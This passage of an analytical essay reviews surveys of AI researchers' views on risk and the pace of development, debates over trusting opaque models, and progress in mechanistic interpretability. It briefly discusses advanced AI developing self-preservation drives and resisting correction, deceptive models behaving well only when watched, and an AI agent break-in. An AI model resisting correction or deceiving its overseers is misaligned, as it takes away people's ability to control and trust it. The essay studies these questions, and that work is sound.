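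Field instead asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Opinion was again almost evenly split, with just over half wanting AGI soon or as fast as possible and just under half wanting it later or never. The largest group chose "eventually, but not soon", which fits both a slowdown and steady development under strict safeguards. Among people working in industry, 36 per cent wanted AGI as fast as possible, compared with 23 per cent of academics, but only 18 people in the sample worked in industry, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

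Just over half of the respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' UCL survey thought AGI was inevitable. They were much more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible, although they were also more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5 per cent against 1 per cent). Tech Brew (2025) reports that they also saw more benefits than risks overall. Believing that AI will become extremely powerful seems to raise both hopes and fears, and for many researchers the hopes are stronger.

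### Why 3 per cent and 38 per cent do not conflict

The two largest surveys seem to disagree sharply about catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, 38 per cent of respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at least a 10 per cent chance, and the median estimate was 5 per cent. In the UCL survey, only about 3 per cent named existential risk as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues present the UCL figure as a corrective to the attention given to long-term and speculative dangers.

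But the questions measure different things, and one person could belong to both the 38 and the 97 per cent. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction some time after machines surpass people at everything, and is certain that AI is spreading false information today. She would say 10 per cent if asked for a probability, but may well say misinformation if asked what worries her most, because it is already happening. AI Impacts also asked people to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while the UCL question included no assumptions.

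The surveys' results are much closer where they ask about similar things, and both groups of researchers worry a great deal about what people will do with AI. AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 per cent calling for substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion, at 79 per cent. The figure for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, was 73 per cent. Among the UCL respondents, the most common worries were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9 per cent), misinformation (8.8 per cent) and jobs (7.1 per cent).

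The 3 per cent figure for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team sorted the 3,718 written answers. Existential risk is one of about fifty categories, and several others cover related fears: alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified safety (1.6) and disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12 per cent, slightly more than any single category. The true combined share is probably lower, because one answer could count towards up to three categories and some answers under "advanced AI" are not fearful. Merging categories also raises the share for fears about use, with nearly a quarter of the answers mentioning malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The survey therefore shows that researchers worried more about how people use AI than about losing control of it, but the gap is smaller than the 3 per cent figure suggests.

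Many AI researchers who see serious risks in the technology also expect it to bring benefits. Bao and colleagues found that the largest group of AI scientists, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 per cent or more.

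### The dispute over asking for forecasts

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey on principle. They argue that it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction hides the diversity and uncertainty normal in science. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticises how the question frames AI, and reports critics' worry that speculative scenarios draw attention and regulation away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

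Part of this criticism is clearly right, because small changes in wording moved the AI Impacts forecasts by many years. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they asked half the respondents how many years it would take for machines to have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better than people. They gave the other half fixed dates and asked for a probability for each. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

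Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made an even larger difference. Respondents expected a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect the same chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Some respondents may have read the questions differently, and only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Still, a gap of almost 70 years suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and worked one out from the question's wording.

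The forecasts have also been too cautious on some points. In 2023 the typical estimate was 22 years until AI could prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal, and 27 years until it could solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. AI has since done both, roughly two decades early. In a later panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

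Researchers who misjudge the speed of progress may also misjudge its dangers, but their errors about speed do not show whether they overestimate or underestimate those dangers. Other forecasters do not settle the question either. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, gave a median of 0.38 per cent. The estimates differ about eightfold, and there is no record of past extinctions to test them against.

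AI Impacts has reasonable answers to the rest of the criticism. Grace and colleagues say that researchers are experts in AI but may lack skill in forecasting, and that their predictions are one piece of evidence, not a reliable guide to the truth. They discovered the framing effects by giving random groups different versions of the same questions. When they asked about extinction in three different ways, the medians were always 5 or 10 per cent, far more stable than the forecast dates. They also published the spread of opinion, so they don't seem to have hidden uncertainty. Almost two-thirds of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

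The UCL question's framing also affects its answers. Asking for a single worry favours dangers that are vivid or already present, and it doesn't show how likely people think their second worry is. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs some estimate of its probability, even a poor one, but the UCL answers would be more useful to a government choosing what to tackle first. The criticism also doesn't apply to several AI Impacts results, because preferred speed and the priority of safety research are judgements about what society should do, which people can make without predicting the future.

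### What researchers expect from explanations

In 2023, AI Impacts asked its respondents whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a particular choice. This meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, even if the decision itself was wrong. About 61 per cent thought this unlikely, including 26 per cent who gave it less than a 10 per cent chance, and only 20 per cent thought it likely.

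Respondents were somewhat more hopeful about 2043. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was an even chance that at least some state-of-the-art systems would by then be trustworthy in explaining their actions. This is a weaker condition because it concerns the best systems rather than typical ones. So most of these researchers expected opacity to last for years, and many were unsure that two decades of work would remove it. This is one of the forecasts on which their expertise should count most, since researchers usually know their field's research problems better than its effects on society, although they have a poor record of predicting dates.

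In the UCL survey, only 3.8 per cent of the answers named the black box as the greatest concern, a category that included worries about explainability and interpretability. One such respondent complained that researchers "still lack a strong theoretical framework" for what happens inside an AI. A further 1.6 per cent worried about whether experts really understand their systems. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked people to choose between statements that weighed how far an AI system should explain its decisions against how accurate it is. On average, AI researchers cared less about explanations than members of the British public who had answered the same question.

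This difference can be read in at least two ways. Researchers may know from experience that a well-tested system can be reliable without being explicable, in which case the public asks for too much. Or researchers may be used to systems they can't explain, and such systems seldom turn them down for loans. The survey data can't distinguish between these readings. Many respondents may also regard opacity as a cause of other harms and have named those harms instead. For example, a researcher who fears biased decisions would have counted under bias (4.5 per cent), even if she thinks opacity lets the bias go unnoticed. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signers of the pause letter suggested the same.

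### Tools and agents

To learn why experts disagree, Field asked them to rate nine statements drawn from the most common objections in earlier interviews. He found two clusters of answers that tended to go together.

People with the first outlook see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks. They also tend to want AGI sooner. People with the second outlook see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. They expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These outlooks are patterns of correlated answers, so not every respondent fits neatly into one. Across the sample, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be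 concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

This helps to explain why arguments about pace so often go unresolved. People can agree about how little anyone understands the models and still draw opposite conclusions about how fast to go. Those who see AI as a tool consider opacity mostly an inconvenience, because the owner can discover a fault, switch the system off and repair it. But if AI is an agent that may resist correction, as others believe, an owner who can't see what it is aiming at may discover the fault too late.

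Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with research on AI safety. Of his respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

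The evidence for his explanation is fairly weak. The strongest of these correlations between familiarity and belief is −0.30, which means that one answer accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a fellowship on the subject, so they probably both held the beliefs and knew the vocabulary.

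Field's own experiment is also evidence against his explanation. He gave each respondent one of four short texts and then asked them to rate the statements again. Three of the texts warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Respondents' views changed only slightly, and the data were not enough to show that the warnings had any effect. A short text cannot replace years of reading, but if ignorance were the main cause, one would expect a clear summary by a leading researcher to change their views more.

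### Researchers on automating their own work

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including eleven current or former employees of frontier companies and nine academics, about the automation of AI research, one of Amodei's reasons for wanting a slowdown. According to the paper's summary, 20 of the 25 identified this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a lower number from a chart in the same paper, where 14 of 25 ranked it as a serious or primary risk. Both numbers are high but imprecise, and they may differ because Field and colleagues used an AI model to sort participants for the charts, while one researcher worked through the transcripts by hand to identify themes.

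Eighteen participants said that automated research would amplify every other risk by speeding up AI development in general. Seventeen feared that institutions, regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, such as whether there would be enough computing power.

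Experts' views seem to depend a good deal on where they work. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company employees said their employers encouraged discussion of the subject, but one academic said that raising it at a university could make a person look like a crackpot. Each group can plausibly explain why the other might be wrong. People in the companies have watched earlier doubts turn out to be wrong, but they also work for businesses that have to impress investors. Academics don't face that pressure, but they may not see the most advanced systems.

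Half of the 20 interview participants who gave a clear prediction expected companies to keep their best research models for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Companies would do this partly to protect a lead over competitors and save scarce computing power. In Burrell's terms, opacity would then come from secrecy as well as from the mismatch between machine and human reasoning, because outsiders could not even observe how the most capable models behave.

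The participants were divided on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments if a model crossed them. One forecasting researcher complained that "the more concrete your red line", the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. Almost all of them favoured more transparency. The study can't establish what share of researchers hold any of these views, because it had only 25 participants, ten of whom came through recommendations and personal contacts. It is useful for the reasons participants gave and for its rare access to people inside the companies.

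### Foreign policy and security specialists

AI researchers have no special knowledge of how governments will respond, so the 2026 surveys of policy specialists add a different perspective. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, experts worried about labour market disruption and democratic backsliding. They also named regulatory capture as a leading concern, fearing that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. This concern counts against both company-written thresholds and any slowdown that the largest companies would design for themselves.

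The experts were almost evenly divided over whether a few actors or dozens would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. A small majority expected dozens, which fits the resilience view's assumption that abilities will spread. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the division to two views of the technology. One is that better models will keep requiring ever more data and computing power, so frontier development will stay expensive and concentrated. The other is that new methods will make it cheap enough for many states and other groups to do.

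The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveys people who work in national security to find out what they believe AI can do. Its premise is that mistaken beliefs are dangerous in either direction, because an official who thinks AI is decisive in war may rely on it too much, and one who dismisses it may be unprepared. The survey is more about confidence in AI than about how quickly companies should develop it.

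No survey yet compares American and Chinese experts' views on what would make it safe to continue developing AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one, but predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority. The existing surveys are a poor substitute. In the UCL survey, which was available only in English, just 8 per cent of the respondents who named a country worked in China. Nationality may well matter, because AI Impacts found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task about 11 years sooner than other researchers did. A Chinese professor interviewed by Field and colleagues described widespread scepticism in China about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

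### The people who did not answer

Most of the people whom these teams invited never replied, and their views could be different. A little arithmetic shows how much this might matter. Let r be the share of invited people who answered, p the share of those who agreed with a statement, and q the share of everyone else who would have agreed. The share among all the people invited is then

rp + (1 − r)q.

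In the UCL survey r was 7.6 per cent, and 87 per cent of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. This gives

0.076 × 0.87 + 0.924q = 0.066 + 0.924q.

The true share is about 7 per cent if none of the others would have agreed (q = 0) and 99 per cent if all of them would have (q = 1). Without an assumption about the people who did not answer, the survey shows only that the share is between those two numbers.

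The true range is slightly wider still, because the 7.6 per cent response rate is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 per cent of the 99,516 people it invited, which puts the limits at about 4 and 99 per cent. A bigger survey would not necessarily help. With 4,260 answers, the error from chance alone is only about one percentage point either way, but that figure is valid only if the people who answered are like those who didn't.

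The survey still has value, because the extreme cases are absurd. We can judge its result by how much the majority who did not answer would have to differ from those who did to overturn it. The 87 per cent would fall below half of everyone invited only if fewer than about 48 per cent of those who did not answer agreed. A gap of almost 40 points between the two groups is possible but would be surprising. The AI Impacts result on speed would be much easier to overturn. Those who wanted faster progress outnumbered those who wanted it slower by only 4 points, and the order would reverse if the people who did not answer leaned even slightly the other way.

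Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This eases concerns about bias by age or region, for example, but can't rule out that worried people were more willing to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, and Field points out that it could skew results in either direction. The most robust findings are those that different teams obtained from different samples, such as researchers' general optimism and their support for more work on safety.

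### Answers from before the recent advances

All the large surveys of researchers predate the events that now dominate the debate. The AI Impacts respondents answered in October 2023 and the UCL respondents in the summer of 2024, before companies released models that work through a problem at length. Field's survey of 111 experts, the AAAI survey and the Pew survey came out in 2025, and Field's interviews took place in August and September of that year. None of these people could have known about the Hugging Face break-in, Astra or Amodei's call to slow down. The CFR experts seem to have answered before June 2026, and so before the tests on Astra.

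The same people would not necessarily be more alarmed today. The best evidence on how such views change comes from AI Impacts' surveys of 2022 and 2023, conducted before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the fourteen months between them, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer. Yet the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Faster progress had apparently not made researchers more pessimistic. News of break-ins by AI agents may have had a different effect, however.

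Later evidence suggests growing concern but doesn't measure it well. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 selected themselves, and nobody counted the colleagues who read the statement and declined. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. If that result is sound, it would be a large shift from the 35 per cent who preferred slower progress in 2023. But the two surveys may have asked different questions, and the new figure deserves little weight without the sample, the response rate and the exact wording.

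Asking the same people repeatedly would avoid some of these problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes such a panel, whose eighth round repeated a question that members had first answered in the summer of 2025. When the panel's average changes, the cause is more likely to be people changing their minds than different people replying.

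### Which positions the answers support

Continued development with safeguards has the broadest support. Seventy per cent of the AI Impacts respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016, and 77 per cent of the AAAI respondents cared more about an acceptable balance of risk and benefit than about pursuing AGI directly. Pew's experts wanted more regulation, and the researchers in Field's interviews wanted more transparency. But respondents give up nothing by supporting safety in a survey. More than half of the AI Impacts respondents said the problem of an advanced AI doing exactly what people ask for, and not what they want, was very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These answers also do not show which safeguards the respondents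 would choose, which other surveys cover, including a study at MIT.

O'Donovan and colleagues read their results as support for the view that AI is a normal technology, because researchers worry mainly about how people use it. The 87 per cent who saw benefits at least equal to risks also fit that view. The worries support it less clearly, because a researcher who fears malicious use might want stronger hospitals and banks, as supporters of resilience do, but might equally want to keep dangerous models out of public hands. Two-thirds of the UCL respondents thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, which puts more of the burden on developers than a policy of resilience alone would.

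The evidence for a slowdown is mixed. About a third of the AI Impacts respondents preferred slower progress and almost half of Field's wanted AGI later or never, so the wish to go slower was already common in the field before the incidents of 2026. In the earlier calculation, a two-year delay would have to reduce the risk by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is only a twentieth of the median 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Someone who accepts that estimate still has to believe that the delay would reduce the risk by that much. Support for stopping is much weaker. Only 7 per cent of Field's respondents thought that people should never build AGI, though a temporary ban was not among their options.

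The American public is more inclined to think AI is developing too fast. In an October 2026 poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64 per cent said development was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

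The gap between the public and researchers over risk is probably real. In the British figures that O'Donovan and colleagues use for comparison, 28 per cent of the public thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, against 9 per cent of researchers, and the two groups answered within about a year of each other. The gap over pace is harder to judge because the American poll came three years after the AI Impacts survey and the questions differed. Americans said whether AI is moving too fast, while researchers said which speed would make them most hopeful.

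## Must an AI system be understood before it is relied on?

Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expected AI systems to stay opaque for years. If people may rely only on what they understand, they will have to do without many useful systems in the meantime. Some experts accept that where a mistake could ruin someone's life, and want models simple enough to understand. Others would accept a model that has passed good tests, as doctors accept drugs, or one that comes from a demonstrably reliable process. Most of these experts had narrow tools in mind, and their arguments do not apply in the same way to a general-purpose agent that can write code, spend money and send messages.

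### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can understand from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors, and its maker keeps the formula secret.

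Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that a learning algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The whole model fits in a sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three; for everyone else it predicts no arrest. On the Broward County data the two models make each kind of error at similar rates. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

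(share of cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules),

where λ is the price of complexity. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

A judge can see at once what the short model leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves that out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one error among 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

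The usual alternative is to keep the black box and have a second program explain its answers afterwards. Rudin objects that the explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a defendant can't tell whether hers is one of them. Even close agreement can mislead, since two models can reach the same answers from different information. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks it quite possible that COMPAS uses only age, criminal history and other factors that correlate with race. Explanations of image classifiers often just highlight the part of a picture that influenced the answer. In one of her examples, the highlighted areas are practically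 the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

Rudin finds little difference in accuracy between readable and opaque models when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, although many engineers assume that readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct faults in the data.

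For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes a rule against using a black box when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require sellers to report how accurate a readable model can be. Both seem reasonable for bail or credit, where the person affected may want to dispute the decision. But COMPAS is a weaker example than it looks, because its opacity comes from secrecy. Rudin notes that, judging by its documentation, people could probably read it if the maker published it. Readability also doesn't protect against a badly chosen goal. A short list of sensible rules for predicting cost would have ranked Black patients too low, just as the hospital algorithm did.

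The larger difficulty is that nobody has a readable model that can hold a conversation or write software. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but she had worked in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data already comes in meaningful columns.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Several philosophers of medicine reply that doctors have never met the standard that critics demand of AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. They relied on evidence that patients got better. Plausible explanations have sometimes led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer until clinical trials refuted their theory of how to stop the disease coming back. If a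 hospital rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic programs because nobody can explain how it works, some patients will go undiagnosed as a result.

Both sides cite a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than other patients, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. Critics take this as proof that people need to see inside such a model, since a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home could have killed people. Defenders answer that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. They say a rule that limits each system to the tasks it has been tested on would prevent that mistake without anyone having to explain how the system works.

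I find the defenders' rule sound but harder to follow than it is for drugs.

A network's accuracy, unlike a tablet's chemistry, can change from one hospital to another, because it depends on how closely new cases resemble the ones the network was trained on. Rudin describes a network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's lungs. Such a network could do well in tests at the hospital that supplied the images and fail at one with different equipment. Trials at several hospitals can expose this kind of fault, as can an explanation of what the network is using.

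*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Trust in a reliable process

A good test result is only one reason to trust a system, and the philosopher Juan Durán has tried to set out the others. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed computational reliabilism, a theory originally meant for computer simulations. It holds that people can be justified in believing a result without following the calculation, as long as the algorithm that produced it is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

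*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) applies the theory to medicine, using the example of a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Four kinds of evidence could show that the program is reliable. Its developers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can also vary their assumptions to see whether the results still hold. Hospitals can keep a record of its successes and failures, and specialists can judge whether its methods and results make sense.

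Durán and Jongsma also argue that if a second program is used to explain an AI system, people need a reason to believe that program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against explanations added afterwards, and Rudin would agree with much of it. It doesn't apply to her own proposal, because a list of three rules needs no second program to explain it. Their comparison with MRI scanners, which doctors use without fully understanding them, is weaker than it seems, because the engineers who build scanners can explain them, whereas the developers of a large neural network can't explain its answers.

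Reliability in this sense requires more than a high score. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It was right about 95 per cent of the time on more than 1,850 photographs. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so it had found some real pattern in the original data. Durán still argues that nobody could justifiably believe someone is a criminal on this evidence, because facial features alone give no grounds for that belief.

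This seems right, but it is in tension with the argument from medicine, since nobody can fully explain lithium either. The difference is what the tests measured. Drug trials compare the outcomes of patients who take the drug with those of similar patients who don't. The face classifier learned to match a label that police and courts had produced, and matching that label 95 per cent of the time doesn't show that faces reveal criminality.

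The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a harder problem, which Durán (2025) tries to answer in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. A system can be right nearly always and still make a rare mistake so bad that people should stop trusting it. The Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds into its first flight because its guidance software tried to store a number too large for the space available. The engineers had reused that software from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

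Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the grounds for reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. This fits Ariane 5, where a formal check of the software would have found the fault. The reply is less satisfying as a defence of trusting opaque systems, because people need to know before the launch which ground is missing.

People must still decide how to act on a reliable answer. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program that correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of blood infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, and another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both put safety first, and neither would learn which course is better from an explanation of the program's calculations.

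### A diagnostic tool and a general-purpose agent

A program that estimates the chance of skin cancer from photographs of moles has a fixed task, and a biopsy can usually show whether it was right. Under Rudin's approach, a hospital would first look for an equally accurate readable model. If there isn't one, tested accuracy is a good reason to use the black box, provided the tests included patients like those it will examine. The hospital can also compare the program's errors with those of dermatologists.

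Some arithmetic shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that the program makes no serious error in n independent test cases, and that future cases resemble them. The highest error rate p that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

3,000 cases without a serious error suggest a serious-error rate below about one in a thousand, which could be excellent for a screening tool whose results a doctor reviews.

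Nobody can write a short list of rules that does the job of an agent managing a company's computer systems, so Rudin's preferred solution is unavailable. An error rate of one in a thousand would also be far too high if the worst error could shut down a hospital's network. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate of such an error is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without one, and each trial would have to give the agent a real opportunity to cause it.

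The assumption that future cases resemble the test cases is an even bigger problem. An agent's actions change the situations it faces next, people give it tasks that testers didn't anticipate, and a new version may behave differently from the one with the good record. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began as a cybersecurity test. The comparison with drugs fails here too, because doctors prescribe a drug for particular conditions, while companies sell general-purpose agents for almost anything.

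Durán's theory is still useful for identifying which grounds for trust are missing, and the agent lacks most of them. A company can restore some by giving the agent a narrower job with fewer permissions, which makes it more like the diagnostic tool, but the agent then loses some of the generality that made it worth buying.

### Answers that people can check

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the source of an answer is opaque or even unreliable. Transpolitica's *Anticipating AI-30* (2023), an open questionnaire about the AI of 2030, points out that people can verify the solution to a chess puzzle or a mathematical problem without knowing how anyone found it. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone who can multiply can check the answer.

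Computer-checked proofs extend this to very difficult mathematics. The AI system writes its proof in a formal language, and a separate program checks that each step follows from earlier steps by accepted rules. This checker can be much smaller and simpler than the AI system, and many people can inspect it. Mathematicians have to trust the checker and make sure the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the AI.

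Scientists can test an AI system's suggestions without understanding the system, though the tests can be slow. Durán describes how researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search the medical literature for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it pointed them to baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Doctors can test such a drug on patients whether or not they trust the system that suggested it. Laboratories can likewise measure a protein's shape to check an AI system's prediction.

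Many of the decisions that worry people most can't be checked, or can't be checked in time. A court that keeps a prisoner in prison can't find out whether she would have reoffended if released. If a doctor treats a patient whom a program has rated high-risk, the treatment changes the outcome that would have tested the rating. Nobody can check strategic advice against what would have happened otherwise. An agent that deletes a database or sends a confidential file has already done the harm by the time someone reviews its work. With software, a company can test whether a program does what it asked for, but ordinary tests can easily miss an extra function that nobody requested.

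People who use AI agents therefore often cannot understand how the model works, test it under representative conditions, or check its results quickly. This is why some researchers want to study the model's internal workings.

### How researchers find features and trace circuits

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei called for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power before anyone relied on it. Deception is a good reason to want such a scan, because a deceptive model may behave well whenever people are watching. Amodei bet that these scans would work within five to ten years, but feared that very powerful systems would arrive first. He said Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

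*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how much work remained in the field. It defines understanding a network as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. Researchers pursue this by dividing the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals.

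The obvious parts are the individual units, but a single unit usually responds to several unrelated things. A model has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers therefore look for combinations of units that stand for one thing, which they call features. They record the activity inside the model as it processes a large amount of text, and then train a second, simpler network to reproduce that activity y from a big dictionary of patterns:

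y ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ.

Each d is a pattern and each a is its strength at that moment. Training penalises both errors in the reproduction and the use of many patterns at once, so only a few are active for any given word. Researchers then collect the passages that activate a pattern most strongly and use them to label it. One pattern that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company artificially strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

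Researchers also want to know how one feature leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced part of a model with features and calculated how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the activity of each later one. The resulting map can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so they cut it down to the most influential ones. Each path that remains is a proposed circuit. This pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other elements, and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the map explained.

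*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The map showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although a more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated alongside it.

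### How much of a model this explains

Researchers have no single percentage for how much of a frontier model they understand, and the figures people quote measure different things. By the time of Amodei's essay, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

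Ameisen and colleagues used features to build a substitute for a small test model, and it chose the same next word as the original in half of the cases they tried. The cases were fairly hard, because the researchers left out words that the original predicted with high confidence. But the two models could reach the same word in different ways. The method also shows what information moves from one word to another, but not why.

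Lindsey and colleagues judged that their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even the successful maps captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, so this result falls far short of explaining a quarter of the model's behaviour.

These results concern models from 2024, and models have since become far more capable. Reviews from 2026 suggest that interpretability has not caught up. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (July 2026) finds that researchers have done most of their detailed work on small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. It describes a substantial gap between explaining one behaviour of GPT-2 Small, a very small early language model, and explaining planning or deception in a frontier model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) adds that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee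 control over the behaviour it produces. A change that steers one model may also fail on another. Anthropic's goal looks very ambitious with 2027 less than a month away.

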